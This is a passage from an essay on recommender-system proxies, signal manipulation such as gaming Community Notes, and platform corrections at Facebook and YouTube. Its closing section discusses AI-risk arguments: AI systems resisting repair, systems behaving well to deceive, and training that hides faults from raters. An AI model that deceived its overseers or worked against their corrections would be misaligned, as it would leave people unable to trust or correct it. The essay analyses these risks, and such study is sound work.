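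In the main version of the model, a majority of users like only popular items and a minority like only niche ones. A "rating" covers everything a user does with an item, including likes, comments and views. The recommender has limited capacity to explore people's tastes, so it keeps only the strongest patterns in the ratings. The minority's pattern is too weak to be kept, so the minority gets popular items it doesn't want. The game lasts one round, so the platform can't respond to the movement.

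In an invented example, 100 people rate a popular book 1 and a niche book 0, while four people do the reverse. The two patterns have strengths, or singular values, of √100 = 10 and √4 = 2. If the recommender drops any pattern weaker than 2.5, it never recommends the niche book to those four people.

| Majority users who rate the niche book 0.5 | Strength of the weaker pattern | What the four niche readers get | Sum of all ratings |
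|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | The popular book | 104 |
| 50 | 3.1 | The niche book | 129 |
| 100 | 1.8 | The popular book | 154 |

If 50 people help, the recommender keeps both patterns and everyone gets their favourite book. If all 100 help, the effort fails because the ratings look like one shared taste for both books, with four exceptions. A successful movement therefore has to make the niche taste more visible without making the majority appear to share it.

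Fedorova and colleagues prove that a successful movement also increases the platform's engagement, even if its members mean it as a protest. But this follows from their definition of engagement as the sum of all ratings, since boosting an item can only add to the sum. The model doesn't count the time members take away from things they enjoy, and a boycott would reduce engagement. Still, a company that judged a change by total engagement could mistake a protest for approval, and in the example, engagement is highest when the effort fails.

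The researchers also simulated a movement with data from Goodreads, a site where people record and review books. The movement improved recommendations for the niche readers it was meant to help and hardly affected the recommender's overall accuracy. But it included 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books, far more than a real campaign could expect to recruit.

### A sleep campaign that increased late-night viewing

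In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to persuade its users to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, generally under thirty seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes how the platform tested the campaign on a random 10% of its users for eight days. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a small bonus to the clips' ranking scores for each user in this group until that user had received a clip.

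The average user receives about 400 videos a day, so the campaign changed at most one in 400 of a user's recommendations in a day and one in 3,200 over the full eight days. Only 18% of the group received a clip, compared with 2% of other users. Yet the group spent 2.18% more time on the app than the control group, which is a little over two minutes a day for someone who uses it for 1.8 hours. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the group spent 14.75% more time. Total use stayed about 0.8% to 1% higher for six weeks after the campaign, and night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

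Luo and colleagues attribute the increase to what they call forced exploration. A recommender that underestimates someone's interest in celebrities seldom shows them celebrity videos, so it collects little data that could correct the estimate. The bonus put a clip of a celebrity asking people to stop watching into the person's feed. If the person watched it, the recommender gained evidence of their interest in celebrities, despite the clip's message, and could use that evidence to choose later videos even after the bonus ended.

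The changes in people's feeds fit this explanation. During the campaign, the share of recommendations rose by 3.9% for games, 2.2% for anime and 1.5% for celebrity entertainment, while the share for books fell by 2.4%. The largest gains were generally in categories that celebrity fans had already tended to watch. Use didn't change among people who never opened the app at night. The campaign also didn't affect the time people spent on live streams, which don't depend on the short-video recommender.

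The increase in use is well established because the platform assigned people at random, but its cause is less certain. The researchers can't fully rule out that the clips worked as advertisements for celebrity videos or made people fonder of the app. Recommendations changed most among people who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content, as the researchers' theory predicts, but the differences between groups weren't statistically significant. If people watched more late at night for some other reason, that viewing would itself have changed their later recommendations.

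The platform had changed what some people saw but not the recommender's objective. The recommender still ranked videos by predicted viewing time, likes and shares, so anything new it learned about users helped it keep them watching. The failure was easy to see because the platform compared total use with that of a control group. If the platform had only counted how many people watched the clips, the campaign would have looked like a success.

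### Which signals are hardest to fake?

| Signal | What a manipulator needs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Likes, comments and reports | Accounts that will produce them | People can target any post they choose |
| Answers from a random sample of users | Control of many of the accounts that answer | Publishers can design content to get good answers |
| Approval from people who usually disagree | Apparent support from opposing groups | Accounts can pose as opponents, and either side can withhold approval |

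Likes and comments are the easiest signals to fake, and fake ones can attract real ones. Menczer's team built a game that imitates a news feed and found that players were more likely to like or share articles from unreliable sources when they saw that many others had done so.

Fake accounts affect a random survey much less than they affect the number of likes. Suppose a campaigner controls 1,000 of a platform's million accounts. All 1,000 can like a post, but if the platform surveys 500 random users about it, the sample will include an average of only 0.5 of those accounts.

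This protection is weaker when few people reply. If ordinary users answer 2% of surveys, as at Google, and the campaigner's accounts answer all of them, the campaigner's share of the answers is

f / (f + 0.02 · (1 − f))

where f is the share of accounts the campaigner controls. With 0.1% of accounts, the campaigner supplies about 5% of the answers, and with 1% of accounts, about a third. Google's correction for uneven response rates would help only if the platform could identify the accounts that always reply.

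Random sampling also can't stop publishers from designing content to get good answers. If viewers rate a video mainly on its opening, its maker can neglect the rest. *After One-Click Video* (2026) describes a similar problem when platforms show each new video to a trial audience. The trial can measure the appeal of the cover and the first three seconds, but not how good the rest is. In the paper's toy model, the amount of new content triples, and all of the extra content is just good enough to pass the trial. Good videos then make up only about 7% of the top pool. That figure depends on the model's extreme assumption, but the problem can arise without fake accounts. A larger trial audience wouldn't solve it, because it would only measure the appeal of the opening more precisely.

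Another approach is to look for approval from people who usually disagree, which researchers call bridging. X uses it in Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate short notes that add context to misleading posts. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain that the system models each rating roughly as

rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

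X estimates these quantities from all the ratings and publishes a note only if its helpfulness is above a threshold, typically 0.40. Extra votes from one side don't help a note much. Suppose there are two camps, with viewpoints of +1 and −1, and all raters are equally lenient. One note gets a 1 from all 100 raters in one camp and a 0 from all 20 in the other. Its average rating is 0.83, but the model estimates its shared support at 0.5, halfway between the camps. A note that both camps rate 0.8 has shared support of 0.8, and would rank higher even if the first note got another thousand votes from its supporters.

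Some evidence links this kind of approval to quality. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 Facebook study of comments, which found that content with a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality than content with a uniform one. It had more respectful language and less engagement with bullying comments.

Coordinated groups can still fake agreement. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, found that fewer than ten ratings could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold. They tested the core formula without X's other defences, so the real system was probably harder to manipulate.

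Blocking a good note may be easier than promoting a bad one, because a note needs support from both sides and either can withhold it. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which a minority of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress the helpful notes they targeted. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down every helpful note, the system stopped publishing helpful notes. X removes raters who often disagree with the consensus, but in the simulations these raters had already shifted the consensus by then. Real raters may behave differently from simulated ones.

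Requiring broad agreement also slows publication. Truong and colleagues report that X published only 8.3% of the notes submitted between January 2021 and January 2025, with an average delay of 26 hours. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), X has since added a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

A news feed can't delay every post by a day, so bridging would probably work better as one term in a ranking formula than as a requirement. In June 2025, X began a small test to identify posts liked by people with different perspectives, according to Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025). Social Media Today reported that X said the ratings wouldn't affect a post's reach during the test but might later help spotlight posts.

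A platform could combine bridging with random sampling. Contributors to Community Notes choose which notes to rate, so an organised group can concentrate its ratings on one note. If X assigned notes at random, the group would need far more accounts to have the same effect, though collecting enough ratings for each note might take longer.

### How quickly platforms close the loopholes

Facebook replied that people exploit any optimisation and that its integrity team responds when they do. This is reasonable, since nobody expects a search engine to eliminate spam for good, but it is less convincing the longer an exploit keeps working.

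Copying popular posts kept working for a long time. Allen wrote in 2019 that Facebook had "not fundamentally changed the way our platform operates" to resist the pages that did it. Two years later, MIT Technology Review found five of the operations still active, according to Salon. A Facebook spokesman said the company was already investigating the problem when Allen wrote his report. Copying probably still worked in 2022. Cunningham and colleagues cite an analysis of the most-viewed posts that Facebook listed in 2021 and 2022, in which 60% to 80% failed basic quality checks. The checks covered unoriginal content, anonymous accounts, spammy networks and broken rules.

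X's response to the weakness in Community Notes is a better example of what Facebook promised in its reply. X publishes the system's code and ratings, which allowed researchers from Stanford and X to measure the problem. X had added defences by the time the researchers published their findings. The same data can also help an attacker, and Merrill and Oremus report that Facebook kept its weights secret partly for that reason. But BuzzFeed and the Spanish parties still learned what worked from the performance of their own posts, while outside researchers had much less evidence.

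Facebook could penalise bait and ignore full stops without giving up its goal of more comments. It couldn't treat divisive posts the same way, because they drew genuine comments, which the metric rewarded. To remove the incentive to post divisive material, it had to give comments less weight in its ranking. It did so worldwide only in July 2022, almost four years after BuzzFeed complained, and only for political posts.

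## What prompted the corrections, and did they last?

Staff at the platforms proposed many of these corrections before the public demanded them. The companies made some of them, such as YouTube's switch to watch time, after only a drop in use or a finding in their own data. Others came years later, when press coverage, lawmakers or a violent event made the old ranking harder to defend. Several of the later corrections did not last. Facebook withdrew at least 34 of the 63 emergency measures it had used around the 2020 election, and in January 2025 Meta began to bring back the political content it had been reducing since 2021. YouTube says it still demotes borderline videos.

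### What set off Facebook's corrections

The best-documented reason for the 2018 change is that people were using Facebook less, though the company also had political reasons to act. Hagey and Horwitz note that it was facing criticism in Washington over Russia's use of the platform during the 2016 election. But a metric that rewards comments and reshares does little to stop foreign propaganda, and the staff who set its point values were trying to get people to post again.

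In June 2018, Republican leaders and Brad Parscale, who had led Donald Trump's digital strategy, complained to Facebook executives about the new ranking. Parscale says the executives told them it was meant to counter misinformation, whereas Zuckerberg had told the public it was about well-being. Parscale is not a neutral witness. Still, a company's stated reasons are weak evidence of why it acted, and memos written before the decision are much better evidence.

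Those memos suggest that staff research prompted the next revisions, which cut the points for anger reactions and the boost for reshares. In *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*, Rosen (2021) lists the reshare change among Facebook's preparations for the election and says it began in late 2019, some months before the date Hagey and Horwitz give. Both dates could be correct if Facebook introduced the change in phases.

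The reduction in political content that began in 2021 had at least two triggers. User surveys spurred it, according to Hagey and Horwitz, and it followed criticism of how protesters had used Facebook to dispute the election and organise before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Facebook began its first tests the following month. By then its staff had spent almost two years arguing that the ranking helped harmful political posts to spread, so the company didn't learn of the problem from the attack, though the attack may have changed what executives were willing to give up to fix it.

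### The warnings inside YouTube

The fullest account of YouTube's delay is Bloomberg Law's *YouTube Executives Ignored Warnings, Letting Toxic Videos Run Rampant* (2019), which the Daily Herald reprinted in full. It draws on conversations with more than twenty current and recently departed YouTube employees. Several had raised concerns about false or inflammatory videos and said they were told, in essence, not to rock the boat.

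Before leaving Google in 2016, the privacy engineer Yonatan Zunger suggested a category for videos that came close to breaking YouTube's rules. They would stay on the site, but YouTube would stop recommending them. The proposal reached the head of YouTube policy, and the company turned it down. YouTube adopted an almost identical policy in January 2019, at least two years later.

In February 2018, a video claiming that survivors of the Parkland, Florida, school shooting were actors appeared on YouTube's trending page. Policy staff suggested limiting the page to vetted news sources, but managers refused. The person who described the refusal didn't know the reason, but said YouTube was trying to increase viewing of news videos at the time. In July 2018, the company began featuring established outlets in its news sections.

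Advertisers had more leverage than staff, but they used it to control where their advertisements appeared, not what YouTube recommended. In November 2017, during an advertiser boycott and a wave of coverage of disturbing videos aimed at children, YouTube removed thousands of channels or stopped them from carrying advertisements. One of them, Toy Freaks, had more than eight million subscribers. A former employee called such videos an "open secret" inside the company. A boycott gives a platform a strong reason to keep advertisements away from a video but a weaker reason to stop recommending it, because an advertiser whose brand no longer appears beside the video has less to complain about. YouTube didn't announce the demotion of borderline content until January 2019.

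YouTube disputes the claim that it put engagement first. A spokeswoman told Bloomberg that the company added a measure of "social responsibility" to its recommendations in late 2016, based on signals such as likes, dislikes and shares, and later drew on satisfaction surveys too. YouTube declined to describe the effects. Staff also spent a year or more on a plan to pay creators according to how much people watched and engaged with their videos, which could have made some conspiracy theorists among the best-paid people on the site. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, rejected the plan before launch, in October 2017, partly because he thought it might trap people further in what they already believed, according to two people familiar with the discussion. A third said the plan was simply too complicated.

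YouTube presented the 2019 demotion as the latest in a series of responses to viewers. Its announcement recalled complaints about clickbait and about getting endless cookie videos after watching one recipe. Those complaints were real, but people annoyed by too many cookie videos are a different group from people who enjoy flat-earth videos. User feedback is a better explanation for YouTube's decision to diversify its recommendations than for its decision to demote content that some viewers liked.

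### Did outside pressure cause the corrections?

Bloomberg published its investigation on 2 April 2019, and the share of conspiracy videos among YouTube's recommendations fell steadily from that month, according to data from Faddoul and colleagues. The fall may just be YouTube's own policy taking effect, since the company had announced the demotion in January and had said it would start small. The timing alone is therefore not enough to credit the journalists.

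Coincidences like this are common because platforms change their ranking constantly and critics publish constantly. YouTube said it had made hundreds of changes to recommendations in the year before the announcement. Suppose that damaging stories appear at random, once a month on average. The chance that at least one appears in the month before any given change is then

1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 63%

even if nobody at the company reads the news. One event can also cause both the coverage and the correction. The attack on the Capitol alarmed Facebook's own engineers, and they would have reacted to it whether or not a newspaper blamed them. And a large change takes time to build. YouTube needed raters, guidelines and a trained classifier, so some of the work must have come before the last round of criticism.

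Timing is better evidence of what prompted a correction when the correction closely matches a complaint. In February 2019, after a burst of press coverage about vaccine conspiracy theories during a measles outbreak, YouTube said it was putting some anti-vaccine videos in its new borderline category. The policy was only a month old and some of the videos were years old, so the coverage is the most likely reason YouTube added them.

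YouTube rejected Zunger's proposal in or before 2016 and adopted the idea in 2019, so the time from warning to correction depended on more than how quickly someone noticed the problem or thought of a fix. Between those decisions, pressure on YouTube and evidence of harm both grew, and its classifiers probably improved. All three could have contributed to the change.

Trial and error can still be working when a company makes a correction under pressure. Journalists, advertisers and legislators can be part of the mechanism LeCun had in mind for changing objectives. Sometimes outsiders supply information that the company lacks, as BuzzFeed's chief executive did in 2018. In other cases the company already has the information, and outsiders make it harder to ignore.

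This kind of mechanism responds to harms that outsiders can see and that make a good story, so a slow decline in millions of people's sleep may get less attention than one shocking video. It can also work against a correction. *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023), a draft by staff of the House committee that investigated the attack, concludes that fear of being accused of censoring conservatives shaped Facebook's decisions. In one case, senior leaders stopped the demotion of right-wing publishers that had collected too many strikes from fact-checkers. The draft is openly hostile to Trump and his allies, but a Facebook employee made a similar complaint on leaving in 2020. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amid the Capitol riot, Facebook faced its own insurrection* (2021), the employee wrote that the company was holding back promising tools, and removing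 safeguards that already worked, for fear of how the public and "policy stakeholders" would react.

A company may avoid looking for problems if finding them would expose it to blame or oblige it to act. A former YouTube executive told Bloomberg that lawyers had advised employees outside the moderation teams not to search for questionable videos, because knowing about them could weaken the company's legal protection. After the 2020 election, Samidh Chakrabarti, who led Facebook's civic integrity team, asked for a group to study the flood of false claims that the vote was illegitimate. He said that Guy Rosen, the vice president for integrity, refused because even studying the problem would "just create momentum and expectation for action".

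### Facebook's emergency measures

Before the 2020 election Facebook prepared a set of temporary changes that staff called "break the glass" measures. Some affected groups, for example by freezing comments where hate speech was common. Others changed the ranking. One lowered a post's score in proportion to the chance that it broke the rules on hate speech or violence:

new score = old score × (1 − predicted chance of a violation)

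Under proportional demotion, a post with a score of 400 and a 30% chance of being a violation would lose 30% of its score, dropping to 280. Ordinary demotions apply only when a classifier is fairly confident, so they leave some suspicious posts untouched. Proportional demotion lowers those posts too, but it also slightly lowers many innocent ones. Of the posts with a 5% chance of being violations, 95% would be harmless, and every post in that group would lose 5% of its score.

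Facebook switched on most of the ranking measures in October. After polling day, its metrics for violence and incitement rose, some by as much as 45%, and it added a second set of ranking measures. From 7 November it used a score called News Ecosystem Quality to raise reliable news publishers in the feed and lower unreliable ones. Up to 70% of the posts from Facebook pages that attacked the legitimacy of the election came from publishers with low scores.

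By the start of December the incitement figures had returned to their pre-election level, and Facebook set 8 December as the target for withdrawing the measures. It turned off the proportional demotion on 3 December and the news-quality change on 10 December. Senator Richard Blumenthal had asked the company to keep its protections until the Georgia runoff on 5 January. Facebook's leaders decided that the measures were for national events that threatened to overwhelm its normal systems, and that a state election didn't qualify. Staff also switched off three measures too early by mistake, and the company left them off because the error was unlikely to be obvious and reversing it wasn't "worth the risk".

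Facebook brought many of the measures back after the attack on 6 January. The proportional demotion returned until 25 January. The news-quality change returned on 13 January and ended for good on 16 February. Facebook made a few changes permanent, including a demotion of probable hate speech and a rule against recommending political groups. The committee staff count at least 34 withdrawals after the December target date, while the Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer gives a figure, based on an internal spreadsheet, of up to 22 "at some point after the election".

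Facebook said it switched the measures on and off as conditions changed. Rosen wrote that the company withdrew some of them "responsibly and gradually" when the warning signs receded, and left many in place through the inauguration. He called it absurd to blame the attack on how Facebook had handled one of its many precautions, and said the people who broke the law were responsible. Haugen told *60 Minutes* that the company had restored the old settings "to prioritize growth over safety".

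The committee's draft partly supports each side. The incitement figures had fallen before the withdrawal began. But Facebook recorded that fall while the measures were running, so the measures may have caused it and may still have been needed. Facebook could have measured how much of the fall they explained by keeping a holdout group of users without them.

Incitement was also the wrong test for some of the measures. A crisis might justify freezing comments in thousands of groups, but only for a few weeks. Ranking reliable news above unreliable news doesn't obviously need a crisis to justify it, and some of the company's leaders had hoped such measures could become permanent.

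### What the measures did to untrustworthy news

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, 2024) estimated the effect from a dataset of links that Meta gave academics. They counted views of news from more than a thousand sources and used an outside organisation's ratings to identify the untrustworthy ones. Between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources was about 24% lower than in the months just before and after.

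Guess and colleagues compared Facebook's normal feed with a newest-first one from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the normal feed. For more than half of that time, however, the normal feed included emergency measures against such content, so the difference may be partly due to those measures.

A rough calculation shows how much that could matter. Set the untrustworthy share in the newest-first feed at 100, which makes the share in the normal feed 59.1. If the measures had cut the normal feed's share by 24% for the whole experiment, the share without them would have been

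59.1 / 0.76 ≈ 78

If they applied only from 3 November, for 51 of the 91 days, the figure would have been about 68. On these assumptions, the ordinary feed still contained less untrustworthy content than a newest-first feed, but the gap was between 22% and 32%, not 41%.

The 24% estimate is uncertain because it compares periods without a control group, and the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently. If false claims surged after the election, the measures did more than the figure suggests. The committee's dates give a reason to suspect they did less. The news-quality change was off from 10 December to 13 January, nearly five weeks in the middle of the period that Bagchi and colleagues treat as one. Other measures may have kept the share down during the gap, or people may have been reading more mainstream news because of the election and its aftermath.

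Meta replied that it had been open with the researchers about the measures. The journal *Science*, which had published the original study, ran the criticism with an editorial. Its editor in chief, Holden Thorp, said that no correction was warranted but that readers needed the context, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. In Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, Michael Wagner, the collaboration's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers hadn't discussed them much. Guess and colleagues agreed that their results apply only to the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, but maintained that their conclusions stand. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* later objected that none of the original papers explicitly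 mentioned the measures.

In a newer study from the same collaboration, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) reduced consenting users' exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% for several months around the election, nearly three times the fall that Bagchi and colleagues measured. They found no measurable effect on attitudes or beliefs, even among people who had been seeing a lot of such content. Such surveys provide little evidence about the very small number of people who might act violently, which was the danger that Facebook's measures were meant to reduce.

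Bagchi and colleagues suggest keeping the misinformation-reducing feed in place outside election periods. They also cite claims by Facebook employees that the company dropped the measures for the sake of growth. Nobody has published how the news-quality change affected use, so outsiders can't tell how much growth, if any, the company would have lost by keeping it.

### Meta brings politics back

In January 2025 Meta reversed its reduction in political content. It said it would treat political posts from people and pages a user follows more like any other post, and rank them using signals such as likes and views. It also ended its American fact-checking programme, relaxed its rules on hate speech and limited automated enforcement to the most serious violations.

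Zuckerberg cited recent elections as a catalyst, according to *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking* (Ortutay, 2025). Adam Mosseri, by then head of Instagram and Threads, gave two other reasons for restoring political recommendations on those platforms: many users had said they wanted political content, and drawing a line around politics had proved impractical (The Washington Times, 2025).

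The second reason fits the trouble Facebook's own classifier had recognising political posts. The first is harder to reconcile with 2021, when Facebook said it was reducing political content because users wanted less of it. Users' opinions may have changed, or different people may have been complaining. If 30% of users want more politics in their feeds and 40% want less, a company can truthfully cite "many users" for a change in either direction. It would need to publish the survey to show that it wasn't simply choosing which users to follow.

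Opinions of the reversal depend partly on opinions of the original correction. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* described the reversal as a surrender to the political right. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was more welcoming at first. It supported moves towards free expression whatever their political motive, and was encouraged that Meta had admitted to many mistakes by automated systems, some of which had reportedly suppressed LGBTQ+ content. It hoped the lighter rules would protect everyone, not just people arguing about American politics.

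Some critics had objected to the corrections from the start. Parscale told Hagey and Horwitz that "healthy" was a cover word for reducing the spread of conservative and Trump videos. When YouTube announced that it would demote borderline content, Holtvluwer warned in *YouTube attempts to improve recommendations by burying controversial, borderline content* that without clear standards the company would slowly push unusual voices out of public debate. In these critics' view, the failure was the suppression of legitimate speech, which the January 2025 changes corrected.

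The 2018 traffic figures suggest that a site's losses depended more on its reliance on Facebook than on its politics. Breitbart lost a much larger share of its readers than BuzzFeed, which seems to support Parscale, but Topix, a site known for local community forums, lost even more (53%). The case against the later reduction in political content is stronger, because the Wall Street Journal reported that it harmed high-quality publishers. Someone can accept that evidence without thinking that Facebook was biased, and can also think that Meta should have repaired the policy instead of ending it.

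### Does YouTube still demote borderline videos?

On an undated page about harmful content, YouTube describes the demotion in the present tense and says it is committed to continuing it. But the company has changed its rules on removal. In 2024 it told moderators to leave up more videos that break a rule but serve the public interest, and in 2025 it offered a way back to creators it had banned under old rules on COVID-19 and elections. These changes could also affect the demotion, because it may now be the only way to limit the spread of some videos that YouTube would once have deleted. If the classifier and its guidelines stayed as they were, the policy has to limit the spread of more videos than it did in 2019.

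The page's only measurement of the effect is still the 70% fall in 2019, so it doesn't show whether the demotion has become stronger or weaker since then.

In a 2026 test, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, set up accounts posing as teenage girls and searched for terms associated with eating disorders. Tubefilter reports that one in nine of the videos YouTube then recommended contained harmful eating-disorder content, an improvement on the group's earlier test. YouTube had also started to show links to crisis services for some of the searches. Much of this content may break YouTube's rules outright, so the result doesn't measure the borderline policy, but it does show how long one problem can last. Micah Schaffer, who wrote YouTube's early rules, told Bloomberg that staff noticed a rise in videos praising anorexia in the late 2000s and rushed to restrict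 them, remove them or keep them out of recommendations.

YouTube is also extending its use of viewers' judgements. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was testing surveys to identify low-quality AI-generated videos and had closed 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views. Creators who never show their faces complained that the campaign was penalising them too.

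### The corrections compared

The warnings in this table are the earliest that are publicly known, so the true delays may be longer.

| Correction | First known warning | Trigger | Date | Measured effect | Status now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube: clicks to watch time | September 2011 or earlier | Staff saw people abandoning videos | March 2012 | Views fell about 20%; visits held steady | Watch time still counts, alongside surveys |
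| Facebook: meaningful social interactions | Decline in comments during 2017 | Falling use; research on well-being | January 2018 | Slower decline in comments; no change in well-being | Revised many times |
| YouTube: borderline content | 2016 or earlier | Staff proposals, press, lawmakers | January 2019 | 70% less watch time from non-subscribed recommendations, by YouTube's count | In force, according to YouTube |
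| Facebook: "worth your time" surveys | By 2016 | Users' ratings of posts | May 2019 | 12% fewer views of misinformation in a 2020 test on political posts | Meta still ranks with surveys, though the questions vary |
| Facebook: smaller reshare boost for political and health posts | Autumn 2018 | Staff research; coming election | Late 2019 to spring 2020 | Less false content in early tests | In place in October 2021; unclear since |
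| Facebook: no points for anger | 2017 | Staff research | Autumn 2020 | Less misinformation; activity unchanged | No public sign of a reversal |
| Facebook: emergency measures | Planning began in 2018 | Election and risk of violence | October and November 2020 | Untrustworthy share of news views about 24% lower | Mostly withdrawn by early 2021; a few kept |
| Facebook: less weight on comments and shares for political posts | Autumn 2018 | User surveys; criticism after 6 January | Tests in August 2021, worldwide in July 2022 | Reactions to news posts fell 34%, partly for other reasons | Meta ended its special treatment of politics in 2025 |

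Changes that reduced engagement only slightly, or eventually increased it, have tended to last. Nobody seems to have campaigned to restore the points for anger, whereas some politicians, publishers and users opposed the reduction in political content. This is only a tendency, because there are eight cases and each has several possible explanations. YouTube's demotion of borderline videos may be an exception, since it has lasted despite criticism, though the company has always maintained that these videos account for little viewing.

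### Legal pressure

Meta could end Facebook's emergency measures and restore political content on its own, but laws and court orders are harder for a company to reverse. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create, including those from ranking, and to report what they are doing about them. According to Tech Policy Press, Meta's 2025 report presented some of its policy changes as the reversal of excessive enforcement in late 2024, and covered the looser rules of early 2025 separately. The American government has attacked the act as a tool of censorship and denounced the December 2025 fine against X under it. That fine concerned X's paid verification badges, its archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data, so it didn't test whether the EU can force a platform to change its ranking.

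In the United States, lawsuits over harm to users have made platforms' internal research public. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk 2* (2026) compares documents from American litigation with the risk reports that Snap and YouTube filed in Europe. An earlier report did the same for Meta and TikTok. The comparison is useful because companies write risk reports for regulators, while the internal documents record how staff weighed safety against engagement and growth. Before these cases, outsiders mostly relied on leaks from people like Haugen to see such documents.

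In 2024, New York and California passed laws that restrict personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents. These laws change the default but not the ranking weights. Defaults can matter a great deal, as Meta found when it hid like counts. But the alternative to a personalised feed is often a chronological one, which had drawbacks in the 2020 experiments.

Lawsuits could also make future failures harder to find. When a memo helps a plaintiff, lawyers have a reason to advise staff against writing another. YouTube's lawyers once gave similar advice, telling employees not to go looking for bad videos. Requiring companies to assess risks counters this, because a company that has to report on a risk can't easily claim that it never studied it.

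## How far does this record carry over to more capable AI systems?

The platform record is a fair guide to how developers will handle AI failures that people can see and reverse, but a weaker one for failures that a system can hide or that do permanent damage. A ranking formula cannot resist changes to its weights, so the long delays at Facebook and YouTube came from people and organisations. With more capable systems, developers may face the same delays as well as technical obstacles that platforms never had.

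### Will patching stop working?

*What failure looks like* (Paul Christiano, 2019) makes the best-known argument that this record will carry over to more capable AI systems. Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguishes goals that are easy to measure over short periods from goals that aren't. A campaign can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help him work out whether Alice would help create the society he wants, because it can't quickly measure whether it has succeeded. Machine learning widens the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goals, because it searches through far more strategies for reaching whatever they can measure.

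Christiano expects people to notice for a while when proxies go wrong, and to improve them or add restrictions. In his account, fixing them then becomes too complex for human reasoning, so people have to find repairs by trial and error too, which requires another easily measured target. Eventually, millions of systems pursuing simple goals would work against any large repair.

The early part of this story fits the platforms well. YouTube replaced clicks with watch time and then had to demote tabloid videos. Facebook's repairs also depended on a measured target. The company weakened its "bad for the world" demotion until the number of sessions stopped falling.

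But complexity was seldom the main obstacle. Facebook's staff understood the trouble with angry reactions and reshares and had proposed remedies, but disagreement about values and fear of losing engagement delayed them. The uncapped scores that made some demotions ineffective are a better example of complexity as an obstacle, because nobody seems to have noticed the problem until 2019.

The platforms offer only a mild version of the opposition that Christiano predicts. Publishers and political parties adapted to each formula, and together they weakened several corrections, but the ranker itself never resisted. The closest case to resistance by a ranker was the Chinese sleep campaign, in which a recommender learned from clips telling people to go to bed and used what it learned to keep them watching. This defeated the campaign without requiring the recommender to understand it.

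*Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) describes five obstacles that could make a bad situation permanent even after people recognise the damage. Some of these obstacles are present in the platform cases.

| Obstacle | Evidence from platforms |
|---|---|
| Anyone who gives up the bad proxy loses to competitors | Parties that stopped posting attacks would have lost attention to their rivals |
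| People who profit from the proxy influence regulators | Clarke cites $17 million that Facebook spent on lobbying in the United States |
| People disagree about whether anything is wrong | Daily users and revenue rose in 2018 while researchers reported more toxic reshares |
| Society can no longer function without the systems | Some publishers lost many readers, but people who left Facebook for four weeks felt somewhat better |
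| The AI systems oppose the repair | None |

In a comment on the essay, Rohin Shah wrote that his main reasons for expecting a bad outcome to become permanent were dependence on the AI systems and opposition from them. The platforms provide the least evidence about these two obstacles. Their record therefore supports Christiano's account of how the trouble would start, but it is hardly a test of his reasons for thinking that people would be unable to stop it.

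In the comments on Christiano's post, Carl Shulman objected for a different reason: he doubted that the world could stay half-controlled for long. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse things like Facebook's click maximisation. If they had already lost the power to do that, they would go on to lose almost all control. Facebook's history counts against the idea that reversal would be quick, since the company had the power to rewrite its formula and often waited. But Shulman is imagining much better tools than Facebook had, and those might have shortened some of its internal arguments. Christiano wrote in the same discussion that his median expectation is that people will align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe.

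### What if nobody can see the problem?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in 2022 that humanity will probably survive advanced AI if people can see problems and keep revising, so research should focus on how that process can fail. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a reply to him, lists five ways: a sudden jump in capability, a system that behaves well in order to deceive, training that hides problems, not knowing what to look for, and measuring something other than what one wants.

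To illustrate hidden problems, Wentworth describes a software manager who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, and the software fails silently. Wentworth thinks training AI on human ratings has the same flaw, because it rewards whatever looks good to the raters. It may remove some faults, but it also selects for faults that the raters overlook.

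Platforms have had hidden problems too, such as clickbait that looked beneficial in short tests and changes in publishers' behaviour that also affected the holdout group.

Yet most of the slowest corrections were for problems that somebody had already seen. Wentworth assumes that companies will routinely fix visible problems because customers complain and engineers file bug reports. The platform record is worse than he supposes, as Facebook's delay over angry reactions shows.

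Wentworth distinguishes worlds where trial and error works from worlds where it fails. Critics object that fixability is a matter of degree, that a technique can repair some faults while concealing others, and that what matters is whether it repairs enough. Wentworth replies that ordinary commercial revision rarely fails in cases where a little more of it would succeed.

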